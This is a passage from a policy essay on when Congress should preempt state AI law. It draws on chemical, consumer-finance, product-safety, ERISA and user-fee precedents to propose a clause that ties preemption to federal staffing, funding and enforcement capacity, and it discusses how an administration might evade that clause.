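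Suppose the EPA starts evaluating a solvent on January 1, 2027, and publishes the scope on July 1. It has three years from the start to finish, plus up to six months if it extends the deadline. Without an extension, a state could not adopt a ban between July 2027 and January 2030. If the EPA still hadn't finished by then, the state could adopt a ban, which would stand until a federal rule took effect.

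A state can also seek a waiver during the pause. If the EPA doesn't answer within 110 days, the waiver takes effect ten days later. The EPA's inaction therefore favors the state, whereas under the device statute a state's law stays preempted until the FDA grants an exemption.

The EPA defined the scope of its first ten chemical reviews on time, then missed all but one of the later deadlines for those chemicals, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The agency mainly blamed a lack of resources, including staff. It wrote a plan in 2024 to fix its hiring and retention problems, but paused the plan after a reorganization in October 2025.

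The budget figures fit that explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) reports that the program's allocation averaged $59.7 million a year from fiscal 2016 through 2022, barely above the $58.6 million of 2014, before Congress expanded the EPA's duties. The allocation reached $96.4 million in 2025. These figures support the third premise, that federal capacity will not grow in time, although the Service cautions that more money may not speed up the most complex reviews.

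The EPA also missed the deadline for all 20 chemicals it had prioritized in December 2019. *TSCA Roundup* (Freedhoff, Karakitsos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pause had expired for all of them by May 2025. The states were then free to act, as Congress intended, but Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that few had developed comparable rules for these chemicals a year later. They may have lacked the staff, or expected a federal rule to replace their work.

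Michal Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 law and ran the EPA's chemicals office from 2021 to 2025. According to a notice from Holland & Knight (2026), where she now works, she blames poor execution and funding rather than the preemption provisions. She has an interest in that explanation, but the flat budgets support it.

Chemical makers supported the law partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but now they can't predict when a national rule will arrive or which states will act first. That uncertainty in theory gives the industry a reason to lobby for a bigger EPA budget. The budget still stayed flat for years, so an AI statute shouldn't rely on that incentive alone.

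A weak federal decision can also defeat this design, because a finding of no unreasonable risk preempts state restrictions just as a strict rule does. EWG's *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026) warns that a House proposal would push the EPA toward narrower and weaker findings without changing the preemption provisions. EWG is an advocacy group, but the statute does let a weak finding preempt state restrictions. States also don't regain their power if the EPA issues a good rule and never enforces it.

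### States as enforcers of federal rules

Congress could also write one national set of rules and let state officials enforce it. It did this with food labels after manufacturers grew worried about differing state laws. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Congress wrote tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. The drawbacks for firms that want one rulebook are relatively small because their duties are the same everywhere, though more people can sue them and courts may read the same rule differently.

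Federal enforcement of consumer finance law was very thin before the Dodd-Frank Act. A Senate report quoted in *State Enforcement as a Federal Legislative Tool* (Chopra and Frotman, 2025) noted that the FTC had about 70 employees to monitor some 100,000 nonbank financial companies. In the act, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and also let state attorneys general sue under the new federal law. They must notify the bureau first, but they don't need its permission and can proceed even if the bureau is suing the same company.

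States had brought about 50 such cases by the time Chopra and Frotman wrote, while the bureau had filed about 350 by January 2024. Chopra and Frotman ran the bureau as its director and general counsel, so their praise for the arrangement is unsurprising, but all fifty states joined at least two of the cases, which shows that officials of both parties used it. The number of state cases also suggests that the states supplemented the bureau's work without adding a great deal of litigation. Widman and Cox (2011), in *State Attorneys General's Use of Concurrent Public Enforcement Authority*, had similarly found "measured use" of such powers under earlier consumer laws.

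In 2025 the bureau itself became the weak regulator. The Trump administration dropped dozens of its investigations and cases and moved to cut its staff, according to States Newsroom's *State AGs expand consumer work as prices rise* (2026). State attorneys general hired some of its former employees and made up for some of the lost enforcement, but far from all of it. In one case, which Connecticut's attorney general attributed to the bureau's lax oversight, 46 states won $45 million from Block, the owner of Cash App, over claims that it had misled users about safety and failed to protect them from fraud. The bureau had earlier ordered Block to pay $175 million, and it had recovered more than $21 billion for consumers since its founding. State offices also have to handle criminal cases and local complaints.

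The administration also tried to narrow what states could enforce. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew its 2022 position that states could sue over violations of other federal consumer laws, such as the Truth in Lending Act (Cooley, *Trump CFPB Asserts Narrower Role for State Enforcement of Federal Consumer Law*, 2025). But a federal court had already accepted the broader reading (Mayer Brown, 2025), and a lawyer told American Banker that the change narrowed the bureau's interpretation, "not the statute itself" (*CFPB seeks to block states from enforcing federal laws*). In January 2026 Virginia sued several solar lending companies under both Dodd-Frank and the Truth in Lending Act (JD Supra, *Bipartisan Enforcement Is Rising In Consumer Finance*). A power that Congress grants by statute is harder for an administration to withdraw than one that depends on an agency's cooperation.

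Dodd-Frank still leaves states dependent on the bureau when they sue national banks. A state can enforce the bureau's regulations against a national bank but not the statute's general ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, so it loses its claim if the bureau repeals the regulation. The act also left open whether states can subpoena national banks, and Chopra and Frotman report that banks continue to resist. An attorney general with the same powers over AI developers could sue over a skipped safety test but, without a clear power to subpoena, might never learn that the developer had skipped it.

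Congress gave the states a weaker version of this power in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which followed a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had about 400 employees at the time, fewer than half as many as in 1980. The act lets state attorneys general ask a federal court to stop the sale of products that break federal safety rules. They usually have to notify the commission 30 days ahead, and they can't sue over a violation that the federal government is already pursuing in court. They also can't collect federal fines, so a company that a state catches selling a dangerous toy may only have to stop selling it. Congress raised the commission's budget from about $80 million in 2008 to about $118 million in 2010, which is a counterexample to the third premise, although the increase came only after a national scandal.

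States have even less power in the airline partnership that the Transportation Department announced in April 2024. The Airline Deregulation Act largely prevents them from applying their own consumer laws to airline service. Under the partnership, more than a dozen state attorneys general agreed to investigate passengers' complaints and refer evidence of violations to the department, which promised to prioritize those referrals. The department can therefore get help from state investigators at no cost, and airlines still follow one set of rules. But only the department can punish an airline. If it ignores a referral, the state can't bring a federal case itself, and the department can end the partnership without asking Congress.

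### Returning power after a failure

Congress sometimes overrides state laws without fully replacing them, and discovers the gap too late. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrode state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. States could still regulate insurance companies, but could not treat an employer's self-funded health plan as one. ERISA set funding rules for pensions but not for health plans, so no federal rule required health plans to hold enough in reserve to pay their members' medical bills.

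Promoters took advantage of the gap by pooling small employers into joint health plans, now called multiple employer welfare arrangements, and selling them cheap coverage. When state insurance regulators objected, the promoters argued that ERISA barred the states from interfering. The Labor Department enforced ERISA but had no reserve requirement to apply. Some of the plans ran out of money and left workers to pay their own medical bills.

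In 1983, nine years after ERISA passed, Congress let the states regulate these arrangements again. If an insurance company fully covered the plan's benefits, a state could set standards for reserves and contributions. Otherwise, the state could apply any insurance law consistent with ERISA. Large employers that ran plans only for their own workers kept their exemption, so the amendment largely preserved the uniform rules they wanted.

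The failures continued after the amendment. GAO reported in 1992 that these arrangements had left at least 398,000 people with more than $123 million in unpaid claims between January 1988 and June 1991. In 2004 it identified 144 unauthorized sellers of health coverage from 2000 through 2002. They had left at least $252 million in unpaid claims, and authorities had recovered only about a fifth of that. The later count includes other kinds of seller, so the two figures don't show a trend. There is no comparable figure from before 1983, so the amendment may have prevented worse losses.

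One reason is that the promoters could keep disputing who had jurisdiction. Some claimed to run union plans, which the 1983 amendment didn't cover. A state then had to defend its authority while the promoter went on collecting premiums. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act gave the Labor Department power to issue emergency orders against such plans and seize their assets.

When Congress returned power over insurance to the states, they had insurance departments ready to use it, but a state AI office barred from regulating for nine years might have no specialists left. Any statute that promises to return power to the states should let them keep receiving companies' reports while preemption lasts, so that they retain staff who can interpret them.

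### Charging the industry

Fees can partly fund a regulator, so that it depends less on Congress's annual budget. Under a 2002 law, medical device makers pay the FDA to review their products, and the agency negotiates review-time goals with them. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current authority expires in September 2027. The fees have made review funding more predictable, but they don't exempt the agency from a hiring freeze.

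Fees can also direct an agency's attention toward the work the industry values. The device fees pay mainly for reviewing applications, not for checking devices afterward. This may help explain why the FDA kept up with its review goals in 2025 but not with its recall checks.

A regulator's dependence on fees is more worrying when companies can choose their regulator. Chopra and Frotman quote a Senate report in which the head of the OCC acknowledged that he issued his 2004 preemption rule partly to attract more banks to national charters, whose fees helped fund his agency. A frontier developer couldn't switch federal regulators like this, but if it paid a fee for each model, the regulator might lose money by blocking a release. A fixed annual charge would avoid that. IFP estimates that a fully capable federal testing center would cost $84 million. If five developers split that equally, each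 would pay $16.8 million, a small expense for the largest of them.

The chemical law shows how inaccurate fee estimates can be. When the EPA set its fees in 2018, it expected to collect $20 million a year. From 2019 through 2024, it collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in every year but one, according to the Congressional Research Service. The exception was 2021, when new reviews of existing chemicals brought in $28.6 million. Because the EPA bills for particular tasks, its fee income depends on starting those tasks. By mid-2026, it had delayed publishing the scope of its reviews of five chemicals for so long that it could no longer collect fees from their makers before its authority was due to expire that September, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. The firm's *Mark Duvall Quoted in Inside TSCA Regarding EPA's Expiring Fee Authority* also describes this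 delay. Delays can therefore deprive an agency of some of the money it needs to work faster. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reported that Congress extended the fee authority in a stopgap law that President Trump signed on September 2.

One part of the chemical law is worth adapting. The EPA may collect fees only if Congress gives the chemical program at least as much money as it did in 2014, which discourages Congress from replacing public money with industry money. But the 2014 level doesn't rise with inflation or the EPA's workload, and a budget cut below it would also stop the agency from collecting fees. The states would gain nothing if this happened. An AI statute could instead return power to the states when funding fell too low, which would give companies a reason to oppose the cut.

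### Expiry dates and protected lawsuits

An expiry date ends preemption unless Congress votes to continue it. Bullock suggests that two years might be short enough for AI, since ChatGPT had existed for less than three years when he wrote. The June 2026 draft had a three-year limit. Companies may dislike the uncertainty, because a state could impose new duties on a model that took years to plan. But they would also have a reason to help make the federal system work before the deadline.

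Temporary preemption tends to become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. A 1996 law preempted some state rules on credit reporting until 2004, but Congress removed the expiry date in 2003. The renewals may have been good policy, but they show that an expiry date guarantees only that Congress will vote again. Congress can also put the expiry date on the wrong provision. Under the chemical law, the EPA's authority to collect fees expires periodically while the preemption of state law continues.

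A savings clause for lawsuits can preserve injured people's ability to seek compensation even while the federal agency is failing. The chemical law's clause is unusually thorough, protecting injury suits under any theory of liability. Under it, an EPA rule or evaluation can't by itself decide a case for either side. That leaves much less room for the kind of argument that defeated the plaintiffs in *Geier*, where the statute also had a savings clause. This kind of clause is also the hardest protection to reconcile with a single set of rules, because a company that follows every federal rule can still lose before a jury.

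### A redrafted clause for frontier AI

A clause that made preemption depend on federal capacity could cover the same three areas as the July version of the FRONTIER Act (disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports) and read like this:

1. States may enforce their own laws on frontier AI developers, except as this clause provides.
2. A state must stop enforcing its rules in one of the three areas once a federal court finds that all of these conditions are met for that area:
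   - **Rules:** A final federal rule has been in force for six months, and requires at least as much of developers as the strictest state law in force on January 1, 2027.
   - **Staff:** For the past 12 months, the federal office has had at least 120 full-time employees who work only on frontier AI, including 80 technical experts. People on loan to or from another office don't count.
   - **Money:** The office has at least $84 million available to spend this year, adjusted for inflation.
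   - **Work:** Over the past year, the office has reviewed at least 90% of incident reports within 30 days and can legally demand the records it needs to check them.
3. If any condition fails for 180 days in a row, states may enforce their laws again, but only for conduct after that period.
4. A company that claims a state law is preempted must prove that the conditions are met. GAO will publish the relevant figures twice a year, and a court may use them as evidence.
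5. State attorneys general may enforce the federal rules at any time and will receive every report that developers file.
6. This clause doesn't limit lawsuits by injured people. It expires three years after it first stops a state from enforcing a law, unless Congress renews it.

These numbers are illustrative. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per technical employee, 80 experts would cost $28 million, leaving $56 million for lawyers, computing and other expenses. Congress would need a better study of the workload before choosing the figures, and should raise them if the number of frontier developers grows.

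GAO supplies evidence but doesn't decide when preemption starts, because Congress can remove GAO's head. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive power to an officer it can remove. An inspector general in the Commerce Department could decide instead, but the president can remove inspectors general. A court would take longer to decide but would be harder to pressure.

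Suppose a court has found the conditions met, and a hiring freeze then cuts the office to 95 people on February 1, 2030. If the office doesn't recover, the states' powers return on July 31. A developer would violate enforceable state law by skipping a required audit in August, but not by skipping one in March. This delay partly answers the objection that nobody can plan around rules that come and go with a budget. Companies would still have to keep track of state laws and be ready to comply again, so they would have less certainty than under ordinary preemption. The burden would be smaller if states continued to accept equivalent federal documents. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers adapted to two emissions standards, California's and the federal one, but not to more than two.

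### How an administration could evade the clause

An administration that wanted to preempt state laws without building federal capacity could assign 120 people to the office in name only. It might count junior staff as technical experts, or give specialists other duties without formally reassigning them. GAO could check job records and interview employees, but the administration might withhold the records. Because a company claiming preemption has to prove that the conditions are met, state laws would stay in force if the staffing figures were missing.

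Money is easier to count but open to manipulation. Congress could appropriate $84 million, and the White House could delay spending it until the last weeks of the year. The clause therefore refers to money available to spend, though lawyers would argue about what "available" means. The office could also meet the 30-day target by having someone glance at each report and mark it as reviewed. A condition about the quality of reviews would be harder to fake but much harder for a court to apply.

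The rule requirement guards against the weak findings that worry EWG, since a vague federal rule wouldn't displace a stricter state one. But it compares the federal rule only with state laws in force on January 1, 2027. If AI models posed a new danger in 2029 and the office ignored it, the states couldn't add a duty within the three areas until a condition failed or the clause expired. Shortening the three-year period would reduce that risk but give developers less certainty.

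An administration could also meet every condition honestly and then tell the staff not to bring cases. Counting employees or dollars would not reveal that. The clause therefore lets state attorneys general enforce the federal rules from the start and gives them the reports they would need to do so. But the administration could repeal a rule and replace it with a weaker one, and for up to 180 days the states could enforce neither their own rule nor the old federal one. Congress could close that gap by restoring state authority immediately when the office repeals or weakens a rule.
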